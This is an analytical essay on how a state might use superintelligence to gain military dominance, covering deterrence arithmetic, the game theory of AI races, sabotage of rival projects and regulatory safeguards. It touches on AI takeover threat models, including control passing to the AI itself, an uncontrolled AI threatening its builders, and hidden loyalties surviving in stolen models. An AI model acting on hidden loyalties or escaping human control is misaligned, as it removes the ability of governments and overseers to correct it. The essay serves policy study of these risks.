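Intelligence and power would rise together if whoever built a superintelligence already had factories, laboratories and an army ready to use it. That would most likely be a national government. Outsiders might see a state take over its AI companies, move their best researchers to a guarded site, and then start testing weapons that everyone had thought were decades away. They might have only months to respond. Control would go to that state, to the few people in it who could give the AI orders, or to the AI.

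Experts disagree about whether this would bring a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to disarm all its rivals easily. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect the AI to be just as powerful but think nobody will be able to control it. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of our work but not to produce weapons that let one side defeat everyone else.

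In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two requirements for the dominance doctrine. The leap in military power must be very fast, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. The AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because even if the United States could win a war against China, it wouldn't start one if it might lose a major city.

Defeating deterrence is extremely demanding. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. The formula for removing every copy of an AI also gives the chance of destroying every weapon:

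$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

Even if the attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. Missile defences might stop a few survivors. An attacker could do better by stopping all the weapons at once, for instance by disabling the network that carries the order to fire. But nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real network, and a leader would have to risk losing several cities on an AI's assurance that it would work.

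A state could still gain a lot of power without defeating nuclear deterrence or gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the winner's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to destroy a rival's power grid through hacking, or overwhelm its army with drones, but would avoid anything likely to provoke a nuclear response.

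### Why rivals might act first

Even the best-prepared state would need time to turn a superintelligence into weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this conversion as a separate problem that an American national project would have to solve after gaining the lead. Rivals would know that they had until the conversion was complete to stop the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this danger could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that made an obvious bid for dominance could expect rivals to corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Katzke and Futerman think the same attacks could start a war, because a rival might gamble that a limited strike wouldn't lead to a nuclear exchange. Both could be right, because a threat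 that usually prevents war can still cause one if a state misjudges it.

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the racers' own assumptions. If a state lost control of an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army, the AI would threaten that state too. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing increases several largely independent catastrophic risks, so disproving one would do little to reduce the others. For example, five independent risks of 5% each would give about a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe. They also doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination.

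The disagreement about racing is partly about what each state wants most. The first two rows below use the numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. The other two rows change the order of those numbers to fit Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather avoid the race.

| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
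|---|---|---|
| Hold back (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back (trust dilemma) | 4 | 0 |
| Race (trust dilemma) | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it should do what it expects the rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

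The two-thirds figure is only an illustration, because only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. But it shows why inspections would matter so much. Better evidence that the rival was holding back could change a state's decision even if its preferences stayed the same.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks optimistic in late 2026, when companies use the same kinds of chips and models to serve customers and to develop the next generation of AI. If a software explosion needed no extra chips, inspectors might see nothing unusual from outside. Katzke and Futerman's case that racing is dangerous is stronger than their case that states could easily verify that nobody was racing.

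If spies stole the model for a rival, the leader would immediately lose its advantage in intelligence. But *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a nation's power will depend on its number of chips as well as the quality of its AI. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. Any hidden loyalty in the original model might also remain in the stolen copy.

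Barnett and Scher point out that peace through sabotage would require security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see inside each project and damage it. Few companies could deliberately aim for that level of security, and a government that could sabotage a model could perhaps steal it instead.

### Safeguards for more than one kind of takeoff

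Anthropic and OpenAI have made voluntary commitments that depend partly on what a model can do. Amadori and colleagues note that these commitments treat help with biological weapons and cyberattacks as red lines. Such commitments suit a takeoff in which intelligence rises first, because developers can test a model before anyone else uses it. They may fail if a model has unremarkable abilities but most of a country's banks depend on it, or if it is dangerous only when many copies are running.

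A government could instead regulate where AI operates. It might require a licence for any AI that controls a power station or decides who gets benefits. But such rules wouldn't apply to a model that only its developer used, even if that model was designing its own successor. They also might not cover a change to a system that already had a licence. Suppose a regulator approves an AI that schedules surgery in hospitals. Two months later the supplier replaces the underlying model with one that can find security flaws better than any person. The AI's access hasn't changed, so nobody has to review the new model.

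| What the rule depends on | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | A sudden rise in intelligence | A mediocre model that most banks rely on |
| Access to critical systems | Growing dependence on AI | A brilliant model that only its developer uses |
| Number of copies one operator runs | Power through numbers | A few copies of a much better model |
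| Major updates to approved systems | A familiar AI that suddenly gains new abilities | Dependence that grows between updates |

A government would need several of these rules together, as well as rules for the people who give AI orders. It could require two officials to approve any change to military robots' software, and keep a record of what a company's executives ask its most capable models to do. To measure dependence on AI, it could make hospitals and tax offices work without it for a day each year, so that any that couldn't manage would find out while the AI was still behaving well.

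Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and technical controls that would let them stop dangerous AI work everywhere if they decided to. It would be easiest to use if intelligence had risen before power, since governments might have to stop only a few data centres that hardly anyone relied on yet, but they would also have the least evidence then that they needed to. After 20 years of gradual disempowerment, using it could shut down hospitals and leave people without pay. A state on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage might ignore an order to stop.
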